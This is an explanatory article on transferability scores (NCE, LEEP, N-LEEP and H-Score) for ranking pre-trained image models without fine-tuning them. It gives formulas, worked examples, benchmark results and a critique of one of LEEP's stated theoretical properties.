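# Transferability scores for choosing a pre-trained image model: NCE, LEEP, H-Score and LogME

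## The problem of choosing a pre-trained image model

A transferability score is a number that estimates how well a pre-trained image model will do on a new labelled dataset, without training the model on it. These scores are mainly used to choose a model. Someone with a new classification task has to start from one of the many pre-trained networks in public libraries, and training them all to find the best usually takes too much computation. NCE, LEEP, H-Score and LogME are four of the best-known scores. Each needs only one pass of the new images through each model and some arithmetic on the outputs.

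### Pre-training and the two ways to adapt a model

Pre-training means training a network on a large general dataset so that it starts a later task with useful weights. For images, the usual dataset is ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The benefit is large. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) reports 36.3% accuracy on PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, for a ResNet-50 (a widely used convolutional network) that started from random weights. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports 85.7% for the same architecture starting from ImageNet weights.

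A pre-trained image model has two parts. The backbone turns an image into a vector of numbers, called features. The head, which is the last layer, turns the features into a probability for each class. The classes the model learned to predict in pre-training are its source labels. The head of an ImageNet model predicts classes such as terrier and teapot, so it can't directly sort chest X-rays into healthy and diseased. To adapt the model to that task, a user replaces the head with a new one that has two outputs, then trains on labelled X-rays, which form the target dataset.

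How much of the network to train is a separate decision. Linear probing keeps the backbone fixed and trains only a new linear head. *LEEP* (Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues, 2020) calls this head re-training. Full fine-tuning trains all the weights. The terms can be confusing, because *ZooD* (Dong, Muhammad and colleagues, 2022) reports "fine-tuning" accuracies for 35 models that are actually linear-probing accuracies.

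The choice between linear probing and full fine-tuning can change accuracy a lot. With linear probing on PACS, Dong and colleagues measured 66.9% for the ImageNet ResNet-50 and 96.0% for an image encoder from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, a gap of 29 points. With full fine-tuning, the CLIP encoder dropped to 90.6%, while Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report 85.7% for the ResNet-50, which narrows the gap to about five points. The two papers chose their training settings differently, so this second comparison is only rough. Full fine-tuning did better on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs, where the model ranked first by Dong and colleagues' own score got 37.3% with linear probing and about 52.6% with full fine-tuning. A score that predicts linear-probing accuracy well may therefore be a poor predictor of accuracy after full fine-tuning.

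### Why trying every model is expensive

Transferability scores are useful because no single pre-trained model is best on every task. Among the 35 models of Dong and colleagues, accuracy on PACS ranged from 38.4% to 96.0%, and the CLIP encoder was the most accurate. On Office-Home, a benchmark of everyday objects, CLIP was 2.4 points behind Swin-B, a transformer pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet. Rankings can change even between closely related models. *LogME* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of MoCo, a method of pre-training without labels. The version trained longest was better than MoCo V2 at recognising aircraft but worse at estimating the position and size of simple shapes. A badly matched model can even cause "negative transfer", which *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes as knowledge from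 an incompatible source task worsening performance on the target.

The obvious method is to adapt every model and compare the results. You et al. timed this for one ResNet-50 on one dataset of aircraft photographs. Full fine-tuning took 161,000 seconds, about 45 hours, because they tried seven learning rates with each of seven weight decays (a setting that controls how strongly training penalises large weights). They include this search in the total because good models can't be distinguished from bad ones when the settings are poorly chosen. Computing LogME for the same model took 50 seconds, most of which was spent extracting the features.

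Linear probing takes less compute per run than full fine-tuning, but a careful test protocol needs so many runs that much of the saving is lost. Dong and colleagues spent 35,140 GPU hours on linear probing for 35 models and seven datasets. On PACS, they spent about 76 GPU hours per model. Each model needed new heads for four test domains, ten trials of training settings and three repetitions, or at least 120 training runs. Their own score took 13 GPU hours for all the models and datasets. These figures somewhat overstate the scores' advantage, because a person with one dataset can store the features once and quickly train a linear head on them. The large savings are relative to full fine-tuning or a research-grade protocol.

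### The task stated exactly

The candidate pool consists of $M$ pre-trained models, $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_M$. There is one target dataset of $n$ labelled images, $D = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}$. A scoring method takes one model and the dataset and returns one number, $S_m$, without fine-tuning the model. Each model also has a reference accuracy, $T_m$, which is the test accuracy that someone measures after actually adapting it. In the ideal case the two orders coincide:

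$$S_m > S_k \quad \text{exactly when} \quad T_m > T_k .$$

You et al. set up the problem this way, and Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) use nearly the same statement in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*. No method reaches the ideal, so papers report how closely the rankings agree, usually with a rank correlation such as Kendall's tau, which runs from -1 (reversed) to 1 (identical).

For example, in Dong and colleagues' results on Office-Home, LogME gave scores of 1.240 to Swin-B, 1.226 to the large convolutional network ResNeXt-101, and 1.056 to the CLIP encoder. The models' reference accuracies from linear probing were 84.6%, 81.0% and 82.2%, respectively. LogME therefore ranked the best of these three models first but reversed the other two, which doesn't matter to someone who only needs the best model.

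Choosing a pre-trained model only requires ranking the candidates. A single score has no meaning by itself. *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness* (2023) gives the example of a model with a LogME of 1 on some dataset, which doesn't show whether the model will transfer well until other models are scored on the same data. Comparing scores across datasets can mislead. The ImageNet ResNet-50 has a higher LogME on DomainNet (1.590) than on PACS (0.226), but DomainNet is a much harder benchmark, and the model's accuracy there is 31.1%, compared with 66.9% on PACS.

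The definition also leaves out the images used in pre-training. Singh and colleagues call methods that don't use these images source-independent and regard them as the realistic case, because pre-training datasets are often unavailable or too large to store. Some methods compare the pre-training and target datasets directly, but they tend to require a lot of computation.

### Two meanings of "out of distribution"

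Papers on transferability scores use "out of distribution" for two different situations, and success in one is weak evidence of success in the other.

In an unseen-domain test, the adaptation data and the test data come from different domains. For example, someone might adapt a model on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then test it on sketches. Researchers call this problem domain generalization. Under Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's strict definition, no data from the test domain, labelled or unlabelled, is available during training. Dong and colleagues use "OoD" in this sense.

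A distant target dataset differs from the pre-training data, but its own training and test images are alike. Medical imaging is the standard example. In *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tune models on medical datasets and test them on other images from the same collections. The smallest dataset has 546 breast ultrasound images for training and 156 for testing. The test images resemble the training images, but little in ImageNet resembles either. Singh and colleagues describe a 2023 score, ETran, that tests whether a target dataset is in or out of distribution in this sense, relative to a given pre-trained model.

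Distance in this sense depends on both the model and the target. The pool of Claßen and colleagues contains an ImageNet model and models pre-trained on other medical datasets, so a set of abdominal CT slices can be far from one candidate and close to another.

With a distant target, the labelled images used to compute a score come from the same distribution as the test images. In an unseen-domain test they come from other domains, so a score can describe the training domains accurately and still rank the models wrongly for the test domain. Both gaps can occur together. When a test holds out the sketches in PACS, for example, they are an unseen domain and also look little like ImageNet photographs.

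### Leave-one-domain-out testing and the benchmarks

Benchmarks for unseen domains contain the same classes in several kinds of image. The usual procedure is leave-one-domain-out testing, which adapts the model on all domains but one, measures accuracy on the held-out domain, and repeats this for each domain. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) lists 1,670 photographs, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches in PACS. Holding out the sketches leaves 6,062 images for adaptation. Papers report PACS accuracy as the average over the four rounds, although accuracy varies widely between domains. The fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz scored 97.8% on held-out photographs, 88.1% on art, 79.1% on sketches and about 78% on cartoons.

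The experimenter also has to make every earlier decision without using the held-out domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider benchmark results valid if the experimenter used test-domain images to choose training settings. For the same reason, a transferability score should use only the training domains.

Six datasets recur in this work. The first five belong to DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test suite, and are still in standard use, for instance in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026).

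- **PACS**: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches; 7 classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house, person); 9,991 images. The style changes between domains.
- **VLCS**: four older photographic datasets (Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007), each serving as one domain; 5 classes (bird, car, chair, dog, person); 10,729 images. Everything is a photograph, so only the source of the pictures changes.
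- **Office-Home**: art, clipart, product pictures without a background, and ordinary photographs; 65 classes of object from offices and homes; 15,588 images.
- **TerraIncognita**: wild animals caught by automatic cameras at four locations; 10 classes; 24,788 images. The location changes, and many of the pictures are blurred or obscured.
- **DomainNet**: clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches; 345 classes; 586,575 images. It is by far the largest of the six.
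- **NICO**: nearly 25,000 images in two parts, animals (10 classes) and vehicles (9 classes). Dong and colleagues divide each part into four domains and report the parts separately, which is why their six datasets give seven sets of results.

### What each score needs

NCE and H-Score date from 2019, LEEP from 2020 and LogME from 2021. H-Score began as a general measure of how informative features are, and a second 2019 paper applied it to transferability, according to *Exploiting Task Relationships in Continual Learning via Transferability-Aware Task Embeddings* (2025).

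Tran, Nguyen and Hassner (2019) introduced NCE in *Transferability and Hardness of Supervised Classification Tasks* for one set of images with two sets of labels, such as faces labelled both by identity and by whether the person is smiling. Their calculation used no trained model. Nguyen and colleagues later applied NCE to a pre-trained model by replacing the human source labels with the model's most probable source label for each target image. The table shows this later form.

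| Score | What it takes from the model | Target labels | Head | Models it can score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCE | The most probable source label for each image | Needed | Needed | Classifiers with their original head |
| LEEP | The probabilities of all source labels for each image | Needed | Needed | Classifiers with their original head |
| H-Score | Features | Needed | Not needed | Any model with a backbone, self-supervised ones included |
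| LogME | Features | Needed | Not needed | Any model with a backbone, self-supervised ones included |

The column on heads matters most in practice. Self-supervised models learn from images without class labels, so they have no source labels and no head that predicts them. Many have an extra final layer during pre-training, but You et al. point out that its output is continuous and corresponds to no categories, so NCE and LEEP cannot be used. LogME also works with targets that are numbers instead of classes.

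Ten of the 35 models in Dong and colleagues' pool, eight self-supervised ResNet-50s and two CLIP encoders, have no usable head, so the tables leave their NCE and LEEP entries blank. One of the ten, the larger CLIP encoder, is the most accurate model in the pool on five of the seven sets of results. NCE and LEEP can choose only from the other 25 models. The best of these reaches 91.7% on PACS, against 96.0% for the CLIP encoder, and 48.8% on DomainNet, against 56.2%.

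N-LEEP, a 2021 variant of LEEP, works without source labels. According to Claßen and colleagues, it fits a Gaussian mixture model to the features of the target images. This model sorts points into overlapping clusters, which N-LEEP uses in place of the source labels.

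## Scores from classifier outputs: NCE and LEEP

NCE and LEEP measure how well a model's source labels predict the target labels. For example, an ImageNet classifier has classes for dog breeds but none for "dog". If nearly all the target images it labels as terriers or spaniels are dogs, its outputs already contain most of the information needed to tell cats from dogs.

### NCE

NCE stands for negative conditional entropy. The entropy of a set of labels measures the uncertainty in guessing one of them. It is 0 when all the labels are the same and ln 2, about 0.693, when there are two equally common classes. (All logarithms here are natural.) The conditional entropy $H(Y|Z)$ is the average uncertainty that remains about the target label $Y$ when the source label $Z$ is known.

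In the original setting of Tran and colleagues, each image has two human labels, a source label $z_i$ and a target label $y_i$. The calculation only needs counts. Let $n_{yz}$ be the number of images with target label $y$ and source label $z$, and $n_z$ the number with source label $z$ and any target label. Then

$$\hat P(y|z) = \frac{n_{yz}}{n_z}, \qquad \text{NCE} = -H(Y|Z) = \frac1n\sum_i \log \hat P(y_i|z_i)$$

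For each image, $\hat P(y_i|z_i)$ is the share of images with its source label that also have its target label. NCE is the average logarithm of this share over all images. It is at most 0, and it reaches 0 when the source label determines the target label.

Tran and colleagues give an example using CelebA, a collection of about 202,000 photographs of 10,177 people, labelled with identity and 40 attributes. The attribute "male" has an entropy of 0.679, close to the maximum for two classes. Once the identity is known, the entropy falls to 0.017, because the attribute hardly varies between photographs of one person. For "smiling", it falls only from 0.693 to 0.521. They then adapted a face-recognition network trained on other people to each attribute by linear probing. Test accuracy was 99.2% for "male" and 90.9% for "smiling".

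They also proved a bound that links the entropy to the quality of the adapted model. Let $l_Z$ be the average log-likelihood of the original model on the source labels, meaning the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. Let $l_Y$ be the same quantity for the target labels after training a new head on the fixed backbone. Then

$$l_Y \ \ge\ l_Z - H(Y|Z).$$

The proof builds a target classifier from the old head by multiplying the head's probability for each source label $z$ by $\hat P(y|z)$ and summing over the source labels. Keeping only the term for the true source label $z_i$ makes the sum smaller, and the logarithm of that term splits into the two parts on the right. If the new head is the best one in a family that includes this constructed classifier, it does at least as well as that classifier.

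NCE keeps only the entropy and drops $l_Z$. Tran and colleagues point out that $l_Z$ is constant when the source task is fixed, so the entropy alone is enough to compare target tasks. But $l_Z$ differs between models, so the theorem doesn't justify ranking models by NCE alone.

Their main experiments did compare target tasks, using 437 yes-or-no attributes from three datasets of faces, animals and birds. For each source attribute, they trained a ResNet-18 and adapted it to the other attributes in that dataset by linear probing. Conditional entropy and test error had a statistically significant correlation in every case they report. However, some of that correlation has little to do with transfer. "Bald" has an entropy of only 0.107 even without a source label, because about 98% of the faces are not bald. Its conditional entropy is therefore low for any source task, and its error is low too,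 since always guessing "not bald" is right about 98% of the time.

For a pre-trained model, the source label of image $x_i$ is the model's top prediction, $z_i = \arg\max_z \theta(x_i)_z$, where $\theta(x)_z$ is the probability that model $\theta$ assigns to source label $z$ for image $x$. Nguyen and colleagues call these predictions dummy labels because an ImageNet label may be unrelated to what the image shows.

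In a small example of the calculation, the model has two source labels, A and B, and the target dataset has two images of cats and two of dogs.

| Image | Target label | Probability of A | Probability of B | Top source label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 0.9 | 0.1 | A |
| 2 | cat | 0.8 | 0.2 | A |
| 3 | dog | 0.3 | 0.7 | B |
| 4 | dog | 0.2 | 0.8 | B |

Every image with top label A is a cat and every image with top label B is a dog, so each $\hat P(y_i|z_i)$ is 1 and NCE is 0, the best possible value. NCE uses only the top label from each prediction, so changing image 3's probabilities from (0.3, 0.7) to (0.49, 0.51) would not affect it. At (0.51, 0.49), the top label would become A and NCE would drop to -0.477.

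### LEEP

LEEP, the Log Expected Empirical Prediction, avoids this jump by using the whole output. Nguyen and colleagues compute it in three steps.

1. Run every target image through the model once and store the probabilities $\theta(x_i)_z$ of all source labels.

2. Estimate how the target labels go with the source labels. Each image now adds a fraction to every source label instead of a whole count to one, so a sum of probabilities $w_{yz}$ takes the place of the count $n_{yz}$:

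$$w_{yz} = \sum_{i:\,y_i=y} \theta(x_i)_z, \qquad \hat P(y|z) = \frac{w_{yz}}{\sum_{y'} w_{y'z}}$$

3. Use these conditional probabilities to predict the target labels, and average the logarithm of the probability given to the correct one:

$$\text{LEEP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(\sum_{z}\hat P(y_i|z)\,\theta(x_i)_z\right)$$

The classifier inside the logarithm is called the expected empirical predictor (EEP). It is equivalent to drawing a source label $z$ at random from the model's output for the image, then drawing a target label from $\hat P(y|z)$. It needs no training, since the conditional probabilities come from adding and dividing.

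For the four images, the fractions for label A add up to 1.7 from the cats and 0.5 from the dogs. So $\hat P(\text{cat}|A) = 1.7/2.2 = 0.773$. For label B the cats contribute 0.3 and the dogs 1.5, so $\hat P(\text{dog}|B) = 1.5/1.8 = 0.833$. For the first cat, the EEP gives the correct label a probability of

$$0.9 \times 0.773 + 0.1 \times 0.167 = 0.712.$$

The other three images get 0.652, 0.652 and 0.712. The LEEP score is the average of the logarithms of the four values, -0.384. A score closer to 0 indicates better predicted transfer.

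### How the head's confidence changes LEEP

Suppose another model has the same backbone but a head that outputs (1, 0) for both cats and (0, 1) for both dogs. All the conditional probabilities become 0 or 1, and the EEP assigns probability 1 to the correct label of each of the four images. LEEP rises from -0.384 to 0 although the features are unchanged.

A less drastic change also has a large effect on LEEP. Doubling all the weights and biases in the original head doesn't change any image's top source label, but it makes the probabilities more extreme. For example, the first cat image's top probability rises from 0.9 to 0.988. As a result, LEEP rises to about -0.14.

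This matters because linear probing and full fine-tuning both discard the old head. The two models in the example would start adaptation with the same backbone and the same new head, so their expected accuracy is the same, yet LEEP ranks one well above the other. Qi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) make the general objection in *Transferability Estimation Based On Principal Gradient Expectation* that models with identical feature extractors but different heads get different LEEP scores.

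Rescaling the head doesn't change NCE, because the top labels stay the same, but changing the head's biases can. If the head's bias towards label A went up by 1.5, A would become the top label for all four images. NCE would then fall from 0 to -0.693, the value for a model whose labels carry no information about cats and dogs. Training a new head would undo the shift.

Two plausible arguments support using the head. Nguyen and colleagues note that its outputs are a linear function of the features followed by a softmax (the step that turns raw scores into probabilities), so they contain indirect information about the features. They also expect a model to be less certain about images unlike those it was trained on, which lowers LEEP for a harder transfer. But confidence also depends on things unrelated to the features, like the scale of the last layer, and LEEP cannot separate their effects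 from those of the features. This problem should be smaller among models trained with the same recipe on the same source labels than in a pool collected from many places.

### The two stated properties

Nguyen and colleagues give two theoretical properties of LEEP. Under Property 1, LEEP is at most the average log-likelihood, on the same target data, of the best new head on the fixed backbone. This follows if the set of allowed heads includes the EEP, because the best head in the set is then at least as good as the EEP. Nguyen and colleagues suggest adding the EEP to the set by hand, but in their experiments they train an ordinary linear head without doing so.

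The bound can be loose. In the example, a linear head can separate the cats from the dogs perfectly on either the original model or the overconfident one, so its log-likelihood can get arbitrarily close to 0 in both cases. Their LEEP scores, however, are -0.384 and 0, respectively.

Property 2 is a lower bound that relates LEEP to NCE:

$$\text{LEEP} \ \ge\ \text{NCE} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\theta(x_i)_{z_i}.$$

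The last term is the mean logarithm of the model's confidence in its top label. For the four images, the confidences are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, so the term is -0.227. NCE is 0, so the property requires LEEP to be at least -0.227, but LEEP is -0.384. The property is therefore false as stated if NCE uses counts of top labels, as the paper describes.

The error is in the second half of the proof in Appendix A. The proof starts from the LEEP formula and keeps only the term for the top source label, which correctly gives

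$$\text{LEEP} \ \ge\ \frac1n\sum_i \Big(\log\hat P(y_i|z_i) + \log\theta(x_i)_{z_i}\Big).$$

Here $\hat P(y|z)$ is LEEP's conditional distribution, built from fractions. The proof then replaces the average of the first logarithm with NCE, citing the proof by Tran and colleagues, where the same symbol stands for a distribution built from whole counts. The two distributions agree only in special cases, such as when every output is 0 or 1. In the example, the fractional values for the correct labels are 0.773 and 0.833, and the whole-count values are both 1. Using the fractional distribution throughout gives a bound of -0.220 - 0.227 = -0.447, which LEEP satisfies.

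Ding, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *PACTran*, restate the property more loosely, as LEEP being an upper bound on negative conditional entropy. The example contradicts that version as well, since -0.384 is below 0. It does become true if the entropy also comes from LEEP's fractional counts. The logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of a weighted average is at least the weighted average of the logarithms:

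$$\log\sum_z \theta(x_i)_z\,\hat P(y_i|z) \ \ge\ \sum_z \theta(x_i)_z \log \hat P(y_i|z).$$

Averaging the right-hand side over the images gives the negative conditional entropy of the fractional counts, which is -0.498 here. Knowing a source label can't increase the entropy of the target label on average, so LEEP also can't fall below $-H(Y)$, the negative entropy of the target labels. With $C$ equally common classes, LEEP therefore lies between $-\ln C$ and 0.

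The mistake removes the stated theoretical link between the two scores, and a model with a perfect NCE can have a mediocre LEEP. It doesn't affect the calculation of LEEP or any of the experiments.

Ding and colleagues raise two further objections. The first is that the EEP is not the best predictor of its kind, because the conditional probabilities from step 2 do not necessarily maximise the likelihood in step 3. For the four images, a predictor that always translates A into "cat" and B into "dog" gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8. Its average log-likelihood is -0.227, compared with -0.384 for the EEP, and no other choice of $\hat P(y|z)$ can score higher on these outputs.

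Their other objection is that LEEP estimates the conditional probabilities and evaluates the predictions on the same images, so it behaves more like a training error than a test error. NCE has this problem in an extreme form. If every image in a small dataset got a different top label, each source label would go with exactly one target label, and NCE would be 0 even if the model was useless. This could happen with 1,000 ImageNet labels and a few dozen images. The problem can also distort comparisons between models, because dividing a source label into finer ones can raise NCE but never lower it. The medical pool of Claßen and colleagues, for example, has models with 2 to 1,000 source labels. Ding and colleagues report that LEEP also gets worse when there are far fewer source classes than target classes.

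### The first experiments varied the task

Nguyen and colleagues mostly tested LEEP by keeping the model fixed and changing the task. Their two source models were a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet and a smaller ResNet-20 pre-trained on CIFAR10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. For each model, they built 200 target tasks from CIFAR100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Each task used all the training images from a random subset of 2 to 100 classes. They adapted the model to every task by linear probing and, separately, by full fine-tuning, and computed the Pearson correlation between LEEP and test accuracy. Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship, with 1 as a perfect fit.

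They repeated this with smaller target datasets. Some had five CIFAR100 classes with 50 images each, and others had four FashionMNIST classes (greyscale pictures of clothing) with 30 images each. They also used two-class tasks in which one class was five times larger than the other, and a version with 15% of the labels flipped at random. The table gives the CIFAR100 results for the large tasks and the small balanced ones.

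| Source model | Target tasks | Adaptation | LEEP | NCE | H-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR10 | 2 to 100 classes, all images | Linear probing | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.831 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR10 | 2 to 100 classes, all images | Full fine-tuning | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0.787 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 2 to 100 classes, all images | Linear probing | 0.974 | 0.973 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 2 to 100 classes, all images | Full fine-tuning | 0.944 | 0.945 | 0.875 |
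| ResNet-20, CIFAR10 | 5 classes, 50 images each | Linear probing | 0.744 | 0.743 | 0.877 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR10 | 5 classes, 50 images each | Full fine-tuning | 0.396 | 0.401 | 0.737 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 5 classes, 50 images each | Linear probing | 0.798 | 0.715 | 0.026 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 5 classes, 50 images each | Full fine-tuning | 0.762 | 0.584 | -0.029 |

LEEP had a better correlation than H-Score in 16 of the 23 combinations of setting and adaptation method. It was at least as good as NCE in 21 and only slightly worse in the other two. Higher LEEP scores also went with faster convergence during full fine-tuning. Later comparisons give conflicting results on whether LEEP is better than NCE.

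LEEP's 16 wins over H-Score are less impressive because in 11 of them H-Score had no significant correlation with accuracy. All 11 involved the ImageNet ResNet-18 and a small target dataset. That network gives 512 features per image, more than the number of images in any of the small datasets, and H-Score is known to be unreliable when features outnumber images. With the CIFAR10 ResNet-20, which has only 64 features, H-Score beat LEEP in seven of the eight comparisons on small datasets.

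A score could reach the very high correlations on the large tasks by tracking the number of classes, which is a simpler explanation than transferability. A task with more classes is usually harder, so accuracy falls as classes are added. LEEP falls as well, because its lower limit for $C$ balanced classes is $-\ln C$, or about -0.69 for two classes and -4.61 for 100.

Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) tested this in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*. They took an ImageNet ResNet-50 and drew 100 tasks from each of four datasets, with each task using between 2% and 100% of the classes. They compared the usual scores with a baseline that only counts the classes. They measured agreement with weighted tau, a form of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking. LEEP reached 0.909 on CIFAR100 and 0.876 on average over the four datasets, while the class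 count reached 0.899 and 0.866. When every task had half of the classes, so that the class count could not rank the tasks within a dataset, LEEP dropped to 0.304 on CIFAR100 and 0.424 on average.

LEEP does carry some information beyond the class count. Its correlation was still 0.703 on a dataset of dog breeds with the class count fixed, and it was always positive on the small tasks of Nguyen and colleagues, where the number of classes was also constant within each setting. But correlations above 0.94 are a poor guide to how well LEEP works when the class count doesn't vary.

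### Tests on choosing a model

Even with the class count fixed, these experiments test how well a score picks out which of several tasks suits a given model. Someone choosing a model has one task and several models. A score that does well in these experiments can still rank models badly, because models differ in architecture, source labels and confidence, and those differences don't arise when there is only one model.

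Nguyen and colleagues ran one test of model choice, with the full CIFAR100 dataset as the target and a pool of nine ImageNet models: three ResNets, four sizes of MobileNet (a network designed for phones), DarkNet-53 and SENet-154. With linear probing, LEEP tracked test accuracy well. NCE was inaccurate for the largest MobileNet, and both H-Score and plain ImageNet accuracy were inaccurate for SENet-154. With full fine-tuning, none of the measures predicted accuracy well, and the predictions for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 were especially far off. They suggest that accuracy after fine-tuning depends on the network's architecture and size, which the scores don't account for. The test covered only one target dataset and nine models, so even the good result for linear probing is weak evidence.

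Later tests used more targets and full fine-tuning. *Transferability Estimation using Bhattacharyya Class Separability* (2021) reports LEEP's weighted tau on eight target datasets. It averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.65 to -0.46. At the low end, the ranking was closer to reversed than to correct. A user with one dataset has no obvious way to know in advance how well LEEP will rank models for it.

### N-LEEP

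N-LEEP keeps LEEP's formula but replaces the head with clusters of the target features. Li, Jia and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Ranking Neural Checkpoints*, partly because they thought LEEP suffers from softmax probabilities that are often overconfident. The calculation has four steps.

1. Run the target images through the backbone and store the features.
2. Shorten the feature vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the features vary most. Li and colleagues keep enough directions to cover 80% of the variation.
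3. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the shortened vectors $s$. Each cluster has a centre $\mu_v$, a covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$ for its shape and a weight $\pi_v$. They use five clusters for every target class, and the fit ignores the target labels.
4. Compute the probability that each image belongs to each cluster, and put it in place of $\theta(x)_z$ in steps 2 and 3 of LEEP:

$$P(v|x) = \frac{\pi_v\,\mathcal N(s\,|\,\mu_v,\Sigma_v)}{\sum_{u}\pi_u\,\mathcal N(s\,|\,\mu_u,\Sigma_u)}$$

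N-LEEP does not use the old head, so rescaling that head does not change the score. The two model variants in the four-image example would get the same N-LEEP score.

Li and colleagues compared the scores on four target datasets: general objects, flowers, scenes and patches of medical tissue. They obtained reference accuracies by full fine-tuning with a search over training settings. For 12 ResNet-50s saved at different stages of training on three source datasets, average Kendall's tau was 0.67 for N-LEEP and 0.55 for LEEP. For 13 ImageNet models with different architectures, the averages were 0.51 for N-LEEP and 0.45 for LEEP. On a group of 16 ResNet-50s that included self-supervised and generative models, LEEP couldn't be used, and N-LEEP reached 0.76.

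N-LEEP did worse than LEEP at picking a shortlist. Among the 13 architectures, LEEP put the best model in its top three on three of the four datasets, while N-LEEP did so on only one. For someone who plans to fine-tune the top three models, this matters more than the overall ranking. But the difference in accuracy was small, since the best model in either shortlist was on average within 0.3% of the best in the pool.

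N-LEEP had a clearer advantage in a larger comparison. Agostinelli and colleagues built about 418,000 test set-ups from 19 ImageNet architectures and nine target datasets by varying the pool, the target and the measure of agreement. N-LEEP was the best of five scores in 73% of them, and LEEP in 1%. The set-ups overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer independent results. For semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel of an image), however, N-LEEP was best in only 4% of set-ups.

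Li and colleagues conjecture that N-LEEP does better because its cluster probabilities are more trustworthy than a classification head's outputs. That fits the confidence problem described above, but their comparison can't establish it, because N-LEEP also fits its clusters to the target images and matches the number of clusters to the number of target classes. Either difference from LEEP could account for the gain. Ding and colleagues add that N-LEEP shares two of LEEP's faults, since its predictor doesn't maximise the likelihood and it uses the same images for fitting and scoring.

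The mixture also needs enough images to estimate a covariance matrix for each cluster. If a cluster has only a few, the fit fails and the score comes out as "not a number". Claßen and colleagues ran into this on their medical datasets. Their smallest samples, 5% of the breast ultrasound training set, have about 27 images. With two classes and five clusters per class, that is fewer than three images per cluster on average.

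They could reduce the failures by using one cluster per class instead of five and keeping 90% of the variation instead of 80%. Keeping more variation means more dimensions, which makes a covariance matrix harder to estimate, so the improvement probably came mostly from using fewer clusters.

LEEP does not need such a fit, so it avoids this failure. Claßen and colleagues found that on small datasets its rankings were the most consistent of the seven scores they tested. Even so, across five random samples of 27 ultrasound images, LEEP ranked a model pre-trained on abdominal CT scans anywhere from first to fifth.

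## A score from class separation: H-Score

H-Score uses only a model's features and the target labels, so unlike LEEP and NCE, it does not depend on the model's original classification head. It compares the spread of the class averages with the overall spread of the features, so it is high when images of different classes have clearly different features.

### Definition and a small example

The definition comes from Bao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Transferability in Task Transfer Learning*, a paper first presented at a conference in 2019. For a backbone $f$,

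$$H(f) = \operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_f^{-1}\,\Sigma_z\right), \qquad \Sigma_f = \operatorname{cov}(f(X)), \quad \Sigma_z = \operatorname{cov}(\mathbb E[f(X)\,|\,Y]).$$

$\Sigma_f$ is the covariance matrix of the features. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature over all the images, and its other entries describe how pairs of features vary together. $\Sigma_z$ is the covariance matrix computed after replacing each image's feature vector with the average vector of its class, so it keeps only the variation between classes. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

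With a single feature, both matrices are numbers, and H-Score is the between-class variance divided by the total variance. Suppose a model gives two cats the values 1 and 3 and two dogs 7 and 9. The overall mean is 5, so the total variance is (16 + 4 + 4 + 16)/4 = 10. The class means are 2 and 8, so the between-class variance is 9, and H-Score is 9/10 = 0.9. If the cats instead had the values 1 and 7 and the dogs 3 and 9, the class means would be 4 and 6, the between-class variance would be 1, and H-Score would be 0.1.

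Bao and colleagues attribute a high score to large variance between classes and low redundancy among the features, and they equate low redundancy with a small trace of $\Sigma_f$. The second part is misleading, because multiplying every feature by 10 makes the trace 100 times larger but leaves H-Score unchanged. The inverse of $\Sigma_f$ handles redundancy in another sense, by keeping the score from counting the same information twice.

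### The link to maximal correlation

Correlating images with labels requires one function that turns each image into a number and another that does the same for each label. Maximal correlation is the highest correlation that any such pair of functions can reach. *Exploiting Task Relationships in Continual Learning via Transferability-Aware Task Embeddings* traces the idea to work by Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi between 1935 and 1959.

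In this problem, H-Score uses the features as the numbers for the images and gives the labels whatever coding correlates best with them. In the example, the best coding gives each label its class mean, 2 for a cat and 8 for a dog. The correlation between (1, 3, 7, 9) and (2, 2, 8, 8) is 0.949, and the H-Score is its square, 0.9. With several features, the score is the sum of such squared correlations over uncorrelated combinations of the features. Statisticians call this sum Pillai's trace and use it to test whether groups have different means. *H-ensemble* (2023) describes a type of network that learns its features by maximising H-Score directly.

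Bao and colleagues connect the score to a classifier's log-loss, the negative of its average log-likelihood. They start from a matrix that measures how far the joint probability of each image and label departs from independence. If the dependence is weak, minimising the log-loss is approximately the same as fitting this matrix by least squares. For a fixed backbone, the error of the best fit equals a constant minus H-Score, so a higher score means a lower loss.

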